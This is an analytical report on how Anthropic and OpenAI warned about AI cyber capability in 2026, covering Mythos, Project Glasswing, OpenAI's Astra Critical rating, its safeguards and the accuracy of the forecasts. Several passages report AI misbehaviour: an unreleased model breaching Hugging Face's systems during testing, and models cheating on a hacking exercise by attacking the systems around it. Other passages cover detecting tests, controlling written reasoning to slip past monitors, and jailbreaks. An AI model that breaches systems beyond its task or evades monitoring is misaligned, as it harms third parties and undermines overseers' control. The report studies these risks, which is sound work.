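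Version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped cyber operations, took effect on the same day. There isn't much reason to think Anthropic dropped them to avoid a duty, though the timing looks suspicious. The old policy required little for cyber beyond testing and documentation, and Anthropic later restricted the model anyway. The timing was still unfortunate, because the company withdrew its only RSP commitment to report on cyber just as it began using its strongest hacking model.

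The public first heard of the model through a leak in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capability and warned of a coming wave of models that would outpace defenders. The leak also revealed two names, "Mythos" and "Capybara", according to Hackermouse's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

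The leaked draft was a much more direct forecast than anything Anthropic had deliberately published. It gave attentive readers about two weeks' extra notice, but it was a poor warning because defenders couldn't tell which parts Anthropic would stand by and had no access to the model.

Anthropic confirmed the model on 7 April, 42 days after its staff first received access. It published a system card with the announcement, the first time it had done so for a model it was not putting on general sale.

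Anthropic also forecast that, given the rate of progress, "it will not be long before" capabilities like Mythos's spread (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). It warned more broadly that keeping catastrophic risks low "could be a major challenge if capabilities continue advancing rapidly" (quoted in CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). The forecast about spread is more useful because it is testable, though Anthropic again gave no date.

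### What Mythos could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), one had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is known for its focus on security, and the flaw had survived decades of review by people looking for such mistakes. It is therefore good evidence that the model can find things experts miss, though a single flaw doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

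The benchmark scores rose by very different amounts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. This is a large improvement, but a reader of earlier results might have expected it.

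DataNorth reported that Mythos turned 72.4% of identified flaws into working exploits, whereas earlier Claude models could point out flaws but consistently failed to exploit them. The figure depends on which flaws were in the test, so it isn't a success rate against all software.

A modest gain in skill can cause a jump like this because an exploit usually needs several steps to work in a row. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of exploits (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step, it will complete about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Real attacks are more complicated because a model can retry or change its plan, but the calculation shows why models can score near zero on tests that count only complete exploits until shortly before they become dangerous.

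Mythos could also do much of this work with little human help. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card's cyber chapter, describes Mythos finding zero-days in open-source and closed-source software and writing proof-of-concept exploits for them. A proof of concept shows that an attacker could use a flaw, but turning it into a reliable attack on a defended company can take much more work. Mythos also saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks.

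These abilities are close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The flaws Mythos found in every major operating system and browser seem to meet the requirement for many systems. It is less clear whether the exploits would have worked reliably against fully defended versions of those systems. Anthropic does not use OpenAI's levels, but if OpenAI had built Mythos, it would have struggled to rule out Critical. In July, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, partly because the model could not produce a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox.

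### The design of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA;
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks;
- the bank JPMorganChase;
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

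About 40 other organisations also received access, for a total of roughly 50. Carvão reported in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model. Some partners could use it through Amazon's cloud as a "gated research preview" from the day of the announcement, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

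The plan was to let the people responsible for widely used software find and repair its flaws before attackers had a similar model. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for instance, every customer who installs the update benefits, so it made sense to start with a few very large suppliers. This approach helps much less with software that nobody maintains, or with hospitals and factories that take years to install updates.

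Partners could use the model only for defence. Anthropic monitored their use with probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Vetting the partners was not enough, because someone could steal a partner's account.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The expansion let more defenders use the model, but it also roughly quadrupled the number of organisations from which an attacker might steal access.

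Glasswing resembled an option Anthropic had described in its 2023 policy. The company had written that it might give models with dangerous abilities to "a select group of vetted users" who needed them for legitimate work, and it gave cancer research as its example.

However, a commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quoted Anthropic's statement in the system card that its decision to keep Mythos from the public did not stem from the RSP's requirements. The commenter wrote that critics could conclude that the policy had failed to stop the release of a dangerous model. The commenter also offered a more charitable reading, that Mythos posed a specific danger, which Anthropic handled separately, rather than the more general dangers that the policy covers.

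Both readings are partly right. Anthropic responded to the danger, so the lack of a threshold did not lead to an unrestricted release. But a framework that does not cover the main danger of its developer's most powerful model has failed at one of its purposes, which is to let the public know in advance what the company will do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* called the decision to withhold the model responsible "yet ultimately voluntary", and noted that little would make the next developer do the same.

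### Whether earlier statements had prepared readers

By February 2026, Anthropic had said that Claude had helped to run a real spying campaign, that attacks were getting easier and that it was running out of tests hard enough for its models. Readers had reason to expect the next model to be better at hacking. But Anthropic had not indicated how much better it would be, or that within about two months the company would have a model it would not sell to the public.

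The remark about saturated tests was the best early clue, and it came 61 days before the announcement. It would have been much more useful if Anthropic had also said what it thought might follow, for example that it could no longer rule out its next model writing working exploits for major browsers, and that it would restrict access if the model could. Readers would then have known of a specific ability to watch for and a planned response, even without a formal threshold.

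Anthropic may not have been able to write this in early February. Its staff got access to Mythos only on 24 February, and in the system card the company described the model's results as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. If the jump surprised the people who trained the model, Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for saying no more in early February, but this doesn't explain why it gave no public warning about Mythos itself before the leak in late March. The Firefox publication would have been a natural place for one. Anthropic may have needed some of that time to test the model and recruit partners, who could start repairs only once they had access.

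Anyone planning for the next model would have learned more from OpenAI's warnings of late 2025 than from Anthropic's. OpenAI was vague about dates, but it named a capability level it had defined in advance and said its models were approaching it. Anthropic gave more detail about actual attacks and flaws, which security teams could use immediately.

### How much notice the announcement gave

The April announcement gave no advance warning of Mythos itself, because the model already existed. It did come before such abilities were more widely available, though how long before depends on what counts as wider availability.

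On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Anthropic explained in the system card that Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered high-risk requests from Fable 5 users, according to the website mythos.one. Apart from an interruption after government action that month, the public could buy a model of this class but not use its full hacking skills.

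Defenders therefore had at least 63 days. Anyone who could get past Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to comparable skills from June, but if the safeguards held, defenders had longer. The length of the notice depended partly on how well those safeguards worked, which defenders could not know when planning repairs.

The length of the notice also depends on Anthropic's competitors, whose plans it could not control. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) estimated that equivalent capability would reach the broader market in 6 to 24 months, or between October 2026 and April 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected it sooner, citing early reports of rival models with similar skills and an observer who thought several companies would have such models within weeks or months. In August, about four months after the announcement, OpenAI said it could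 not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Astra was unreleased at the time, so this is evidence that another developer had caught up, but not that attackers could use such a model.

These abilities are expected to spread rapidly, partly because of how Mythos got them. According to Data Protection Report, Anthropic did not design them as offensive tools. They were a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, programming and working independently. If that is right, every company pursuing the same improvements may produce a model with similar hacking abilities, whether or not it intends to.

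Anthropic's history complicates this argument somewhat. A few months earlier, the company had deliberately made Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, and attackers use much the same skill. If Mythos benefited from that work, a company that had not done it might take longer to catch up. The basic argument still seems sound, because every leading developer is trying to improve general programming ability.

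Even the longer estimates left defenders outside the programme fairly little time. A software company can often repair a known flaw within weeks, but replacing old equipment in a hospital or power plant may take years. Glasswing partners had a great advantage because they could start using the model immediately. Everyone else mainly learned to expect many urgent updates.

### The marketing objection

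Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos as dangerous. Calling a model too powerful to release also implies that its maker is ahead of its rivals. Restricted access can make a product more desirable, and several of the first users were large companies that might pay for it once their free credits ran out. Amazon's notice of the preview reads like a normal product launch and calls Mythos a "fundamentally new model class".

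An article by Tech Jacks Solutions examined public remarks by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that Mythos's abilities had emerged without targeted cyber training. Outsiders could confirm that Clark had said this but not that it was true. The article compared such remarks to a company's internal audit, which counts as evidence but does not replace an independent check.

Willison, who sells no AI models, acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he thought the restriction on Mythos "sounds necessary". He thought so partly because open-source maintainers had recently noticed a sudden improvement in the AI-written security reports they received. Earlier reports had mostly wasted their time, but many of the new ones described real flaws. The maintainers had no stake in Anthropic's launch, and their experience did not depend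 on its account of Mythos.

Another reply is that other people can check many of Anthropic's claims. If the company tells a maintainer about a flaw in a browser, the maintainer can run the exploit and see whether it works. If Anthropic invented thousands of serious flaws, the companies that received the reports would soon find out. Google's involvement is also some evidence for the claims, since it competes with Anthropic and has little reason to help exaggerate a rival's product. But the partners weren't entirely neutral, because they received free use of the model and good publicity. The total of 10,000 flaws was also published by Anthropic itself.

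Restricting the model also cost Anthropic at least two months of sales of its best model. When Anthropic released a successor to the public, it blocked work that many legitimate security customers would have paid for. A company interested only in attention could have issued the same warnings and sold the model anyway. But an invitation-only launch can also build demand for a later product, and Anthropic had one ready nine weeks later.

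The objection is a good reason to doubt claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how the abilities arose or how far ahead of its competitors it was, but not to dismiss the main warning. The flaws were real enough that other companies worked on them, and a model that can find such flaws is useful to attackers regardless of what its developer hopes to gain by saying so.

### Anthropic's statements since the summer

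Anthropic's later statements on cyber capability have again been mostly about existing models. In a system card from late summer 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. They matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including one on the Firefox browser. These comparisons show that progress continued after April, but they are not forecasts of what would come next.

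By autumn Anthropic had turned Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Each level includes Mythos 5.1 and "new models moving forward", and the original partners move to the Specialized Access level. This commits the company to giving defenders its coming models through the programme, but the commitment doesn't include a forecast of how much better at hacking the next model is likely to be.

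## OpenAI's August 2026 notice that Astra might be Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

### Four weeks from suspicion to release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
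|---|---|
| First days of August | Internal tests show large gains in Astra's programming and hacking skills |
| Night of 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes the notice |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that much of its work with Astra is still paused, and says it will revise its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
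| 1 September | OpenAI says that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra and its system card |

In August 2026 OpenAI named the model, Astra, and the level it might reach, Critical, and quoted its definition of that level. Its warnings of late 2025 had not named a model. Because Astra was already in testing, readers could expect to learn within weeks whether the concern was justified.

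The notice was more precise than the earlier warnings because it was mainly a report of what OpenAI had found the night before, rather than a forecast. OpenAI wrote that it was "applying the same principle" as in its June 2025 post on biology, but that post was about future models. The notice contained no test scores, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's concern on trust until it published the evidence in September.

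The September rating was firmer than OpenAI's earlier High ratings in cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes the model "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", so the rating was not precautionary. Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary.

### Signs in the earlier system cards

OpenAI was already testing for Critical capability in the spring. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, covers a test called VulnLMP, in which a model tries to build a complete chain of exploits against real software, and GPT-5.5 failed to do so. According to the passage quoted in MindFort's *How good is GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity*, the model searched widely enough but lacked "exploit development judgment". It struggled to decide which leads deserved more work and to turn a crash into something an attacker could control.

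GPT-5.6 Sol still could not complete a browser exploit in July. When OpenAI announced the model, it cautioned that test thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and cited this uncertainty as one reason to release it in phases. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders an opportunity that "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve".

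Outside tests suggested that models could already do part of what the Critical definition describes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol had discovered several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. So by April, OpenAI's models could find serious unknown flaws, but they mainly lacked the ability to turn those flaws into complete attacks on well-defended software.

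A careful reader could have worked this out in July, but the six main points at the head of the GPT-5.6 card did not include a warning that the next model might be Critical. OpenAI had included such a forecast about High in its November and December 2025 cards, and a similar sentence on 9 July would have given readers four more weeks' notice. OpenAI may not have had grounds for one then, since the tests that changed its mind took place in August.

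### The tests behind the rating

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. The second is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a mostly new set of cyber tests. OpenAI had based the first High rating on capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, but retired both because models now solved nearly every task in them. OpenAI published a numerical threshold for each of its current Critical tests in biology, but the text of the cyber chapter gives none, so the cyber rating depends on OpenAI's overall judgement of the results.

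#### A perfect score and a memory problem

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript from websites. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and its fix, and must build an exploit. The test divides progress into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The score for each flaw is the share of steps the model achieves over five attempts, and reaching the last step earns full marks.

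Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the flaws were public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw that OpenAI had given it. It then recalled a flaw from 2024, used that to attack the program and received full marks.

Recalling an old flaw helps an attacker only if the target has not patched it. More importantly, ExploitBench does not require a model to discover flaws, and V8 lacks some of the protections of a complete browser. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Astra can build exploits, but it comes nowhere near meeting either condition.

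#### Twenty recent flaws

To keep Astra from relying on what it remembered from training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws. V8's maintainers disclosed these flaws between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol did and used far less text to do it. OpenAI ran the test with the permissions it gives vetted defenders, so an ordinary user would not get the same results.

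Astra also found two previously undisclosed flaws and used them in its exploits. These zero-days are better evidence than the score because the model could not have memorised them. They are directly relevant to the first condition, but they came from tests of a single browser component, and the condition refers to many systems.

Another new test, Sandbox Bench, covers more kinds of software. It has 22 challenges based on flaws in programs like those OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved 1. OpenAI said its security does not depend on these programs alone, because further layers of protection surround them.

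#### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from two long experiments on widely used, hardened software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser experiment, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the browser's official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to it, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single web file in the browser then let the attacker run commands on the computer.

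In the operating system experiment, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that the model had combined several flaws to do this, but according to the system card it had used only one. The result is serious either way, though an attacker would first need some access to the machine.

These experiments match most of the first condition. Astra found zero-days in real, hardened software and exploited them without technical help. The experts' request to try the official browser was a human intervention, but it only corrected the target.

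Having the source code made Astra's work easier. Attackers often don't have it, but that matters less because Astra is also very good at working out how finished programs operate. On SRE-Bench, 262 such puzzles that OpenAI designed to avoid the memory problem, Astra fully solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

### What Irregular found

The card's chapter on cyber capability includes results from only one outside tester, Irregular, which had tested OpenAI's earlier models. Irregular ran three sets of tests without access to the public internet.

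| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| CyScenarioBench: long, multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 solved, 27% average success | 9 of 10 solved, 59% average success |
| Shorter challenges | – | 20 of 22 solved |

The FrontierCyber result partly fills a gap in OpenAI's evidence because it covers many more targets. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database.

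But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experiments, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI gave the model web access and many hours on each target, which may explain the difference. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", which OpenAI's framework does not define.

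CyScenarioBench is the best evidence on the second condition. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of its challenges in February, so OpenAI's models improved a great deal in seven months. However, Astra's average success rate at evading detection was 52%, about the same as GPT-5's 51% a year earlier. Irregular has changed its challenges since then, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that OpenAI's models have become much stealthier. A model that security teams notice about half the time would struggle to complete an attack on a well-defended organisation.

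### How well the evidence fits the definition

| Evidence | First condition: zero-day exploits in many hardened systems | Second condition: whole novel attacks on hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Shows exploit-building, from known flaws | Not tested |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | Two zero-days, in tests of one component | Not tested |
| Browser and operating system | Meets the description for two targets | Partial: Astra worked from a general goal, but against single products |
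| FrontierCyber | Many targets, but none fully hardened | Not tested |
| CyScenarioBench | Not its purpose | Partial: long attacks, but doubtful stealth |

OpenAI's case is much stronger on the first condition, and meeting one is enough. But that condition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI demonstrated complete attacks on only two hardened products. Irregular's broader results don't include any fully hardened products. A sceptic could reasonably say that Astra had met the description for only a few systems.

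The rating still seems right. A browser and an operating system kernel are among the hardest targets in common use, and a model that can break into both in under three days probably has a good chance against less protected software. If OpenAI had waited for a long list of successes, it would also have developed the model for longer without the safeguards.

A Critical rating would have been much harder to justify under OpenAI's original definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", and Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges. A model could have been extremely dangerous without meeting that requirement. OpenAI relaxed the wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems" in April 2025.

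### What changed after 7 August

Under the notice, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, including its written reasoning, and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

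OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains how the monitoring works. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

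OpenAI later added behavioural tests that a version of Astra had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment because the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not make that argument for Astra. In the system card, it cited the model's "ability to act autonomously" as a reason its framework required safeguards even for internal use.

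#### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also slowed down partly because of a breach in July. While OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and later said they would have prevented the breach.

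OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. The pause affected some of Astra's training, but OpenAI had begun slowing down before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the August notice did not cause the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

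| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause of research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning runs | Both, as OpenAI described it on 18 August |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | Astra notice |
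| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | Astra notice |
| Restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | Astra's Critical rating |

OpenAI added to the confusion in its 18 August post by saying that the two events "together" had made the work more urgent. News reports also combined them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) named the breach in the headline but Astra in the summary. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) did much the same.

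The notice led to narrower steps than a general halt. On 18 August, eleven days after the notice, OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

### The safeguards at release

OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend these functions to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, a level of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The table covers work that defenders might legitimately request and shows how much of it Astra completed.

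| Type of work | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks with permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every request to find, analyse or repair flaws, but it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work that was not limited to those purposes. If the restrictions hold, they therefore keep most of the ability behind the Critical rating from ordinary users.

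The limits also hinder defenders. A company that can't write an exploit for a suspected flaw may struggle to tell whether it needs urgent repair. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work by businesses and government agencies. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

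OpenAI had better results against jailbreaks than in February. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra without its other safeguards refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had chosen these prompts because they worked on older models, so the comparison somewhat favors Astra. Four outside companies then tested Astra with its other safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

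The safeguards against Astra itself are harder to assess. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very hard hacking exercise and can cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 9 September OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability", partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

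Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, but some of Astra's skills could make monitoring less effective. The UK's AISI found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning down. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. In one of OpenAI's tests, monitors given only the model's reasoning missed some attacks, while those also given its actions caught them all. This supports monitoring both, as OpenAI does.

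When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors the model as it works but doesn't approve each action first. OpenAI can pause or end a conversation, but it conceded that harm can occur before the system intervenes. For some requests made through its API, OpenAI can't connect separate steps into one task or pause that task automatically. These gaps matter more for a model that can attack hardened software than for earlier models.

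### Whether OpenAI may release a Critical model

In December 2025 Axios described Critical as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly". Nine months later, OpenAI released a Critical model to the public. Its April 2025 framework does not prohibit such a release.

Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a model if the group is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can also ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI applies the same procedure to High and Critical models, but its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that Critical models also need adequate safeguards during development. Axios would have been right to say that a Critical model is unsafe to release without adequate safeguards.

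The stricter reading probably comes from the 2023 framework. It allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Those limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a model with Critical abilities if it judged that safeguards reduced the risk to medium. Since 2025, the rating has described the model's ability, so safeguards don't change Astra's rating.

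It is less clear that OpenAI followed the rule on development, which requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still only planning the revision it had expected to make before any model reached Critical.

In August, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed its new requirements. It could argue that this was enough, because it had specified controls on the day of the notice and had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. But the framework also calls for additional safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and the company was still defining some of its new requirements in the weeks after the notice. The partial pause was a sensible response to the danger, but it fell short of the halt that the framework's wording suggests.

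OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI keeps the full report behind that decision internal because some of its details could help attackers. Outsiders can read a public summary and the results of the external tests, but they can't check how OpenAI weighed the remaining risk. The company also hasn't given a measurable standard for "sufficiently minimize" that outsiders could apply to Astra or to the next Critical model.

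## How accurate and how early the warnings were

OpenAI has the best record, but it judged its own forecasts. By its own ratings, all of its cyber warnings came true, 25 to 79 days after it published them. Google has not announced that any model reached the level in its alert, and Anthropic's statements did not specify a level for models to reach.

### The warnings and their lead times

The table covers the companies' deliberate public warnings about cyber capability, so it leaves out the leaked draft about Mythos. OpenAI's November forecast has two rows because the same sentence appears in the December *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*. Anthropic had no threshold for a model to cross, so the table uses the event that best fits each of Anthropic's statements. The lead times for Anthropic are the least reliable, because almost any vague forecast looks right when the event is chosen afterwards.

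| Published | Warning | Event | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 May 2025 | Google: models "may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future" | A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Not reached by February 2026; unclear since | None yet |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic: barriers to sophisticated attacks will keep dropping | Mythos Preview announced, 7 April 2026 | Fits, but the forecast could hardly fail | 145 days |
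| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI: models will cross High "in the near future" | First High rating, 5 February 2026 | True, on a precautionary rating | 79 days |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI: planning "as though each new model could reach" High | Same | Same | 57 days |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI: the November sentence again | Same | Same | 49 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 4.6 has saturated its cyber tests | Mythos Preview announced | Fits, but named no level | 61 days |
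| Early March 2026 | Anthropic: the gap between finding and exploiting flaws won't last long | Mythos Preview announced | Fits | About a month |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: "it will not be long before" such capabilities spread | OpenAI's notice about Astra, 7 August 2026 | True of one rival, whose model was unreleased | 122 days |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: can't rule out Critical in Astra | Critical rating, 1 September; release, 3 September | True | 25 and 27 days |

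The card of 18 November came 79 days before 5 February, and the post of 10 December came 57 days before it. The Astra notice of 7 August came 27 days before the release on 3 September.

The last of these figures depends partly on when OpenAI chose to release Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that a pause had already delayed the release by some weeks. If two of those weeks fell after 7 August, the public would have had only 13 days' notice without the pause. A company can give more notice by delaying a release, which helps defenders but doesn't show that it saw the danger earlier.

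The table also can't show events that came without a warning. The companies did the least to forecast the two largest jumps of 2026. OpenAI forecast the High level in two system cards but never forecast Critical. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* of 26 June 2026 still placed the company's newest models below Critical, 42 days before the Astra notice. Anthropic gave no deliberate warning of Mythos itself.

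### Counting only proven capability

The 79-day count ends at a precautionary rating. If the forecast was about what models can do, the count should instead end when someone showed that a model had the forecast capability.

OpenAI has not announced such a date for High. It gave its first non-precautionary cyber rating on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical. A model at that level can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, so it has also removed the bottlenecks in the definition of High. This makes 1 September 2026 the latest reasonable date for High.

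| Event that ends the count | From the November card | From the December post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can't rule out High (5 February 2026) | 79 days | 57 days |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking solves 5 of 11 long attacks in Irregular's tests (card of 5 March) | 107 days | 85 days |
| OpenAI finds that Astra meets Critical (1 September) | 287 days | 265 days |

OpenAI's warning looks earlier but less accurate under a stricter standard for what counts as fulfilling it. By a weak standard, the forecast came true within 79 days. By a strong standard, it came more than nine months ahead of the event, but few readers in November 2025 would have taken "the near future" to mean the following September. OpenAI can fairly claim either accurate timing or a long lead time, but not both.

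OpenAI gave notice of Astra's capability on 7 August, 27 days before the release, and confirmed it 25 days after the notice. But Astra presumably had most of the capability by 7 August, since OpenAI was already reporting test results, so the notice gave little or no advance warning of the capability itself.

### Why the warnings can't have an accuracy score

Forecasters usually grade themselves with the Brier score. For a forecast with probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

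None of the companies' warnings included a probability, so readers have to assume one to score them. OpenAI's November forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.16 if "we expect" means 60% and 0.0025, or 64 times lower, if it means 95%.

The forecast also had no deadline, so its score depends on the date chosen. It had not come true by 31 January 2026, and if it is read as a 95% probability, it scores 0.90 on that date, close to the worst possible score. It had come true by 28 February, but only if a precautionary rating counts.

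A forecast should also tell people something they didn't already believe. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) said the December warning should surprise "exactly no one". If that was the general view, OpenAI told security professionals little by predicting that its models would eventually reach high cyber capability. It would have been more useful to predict when they would reach it.

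The November card contains a much better forecast, by METR, about a different danger. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it would succeed at half of the software tasks that take a human expert that long. OpenAI reported METR's view that further development was unlikely to raise the time horizon to 20 hours within six months. "Unlikely" is not a probability, but the forecast specifies a quantity, a value and a deadline. METR also measures time horizons itself, though it uses a published method and does not build the models it tests.

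OpenAI could have written its own forecast in this form, for example by putting a 70% chance on releasing a model before 1 April 2026 that passed all three canary thresholds. That forecast would have scored 0.09 and given attackers no useful information.

### Counting releases instead

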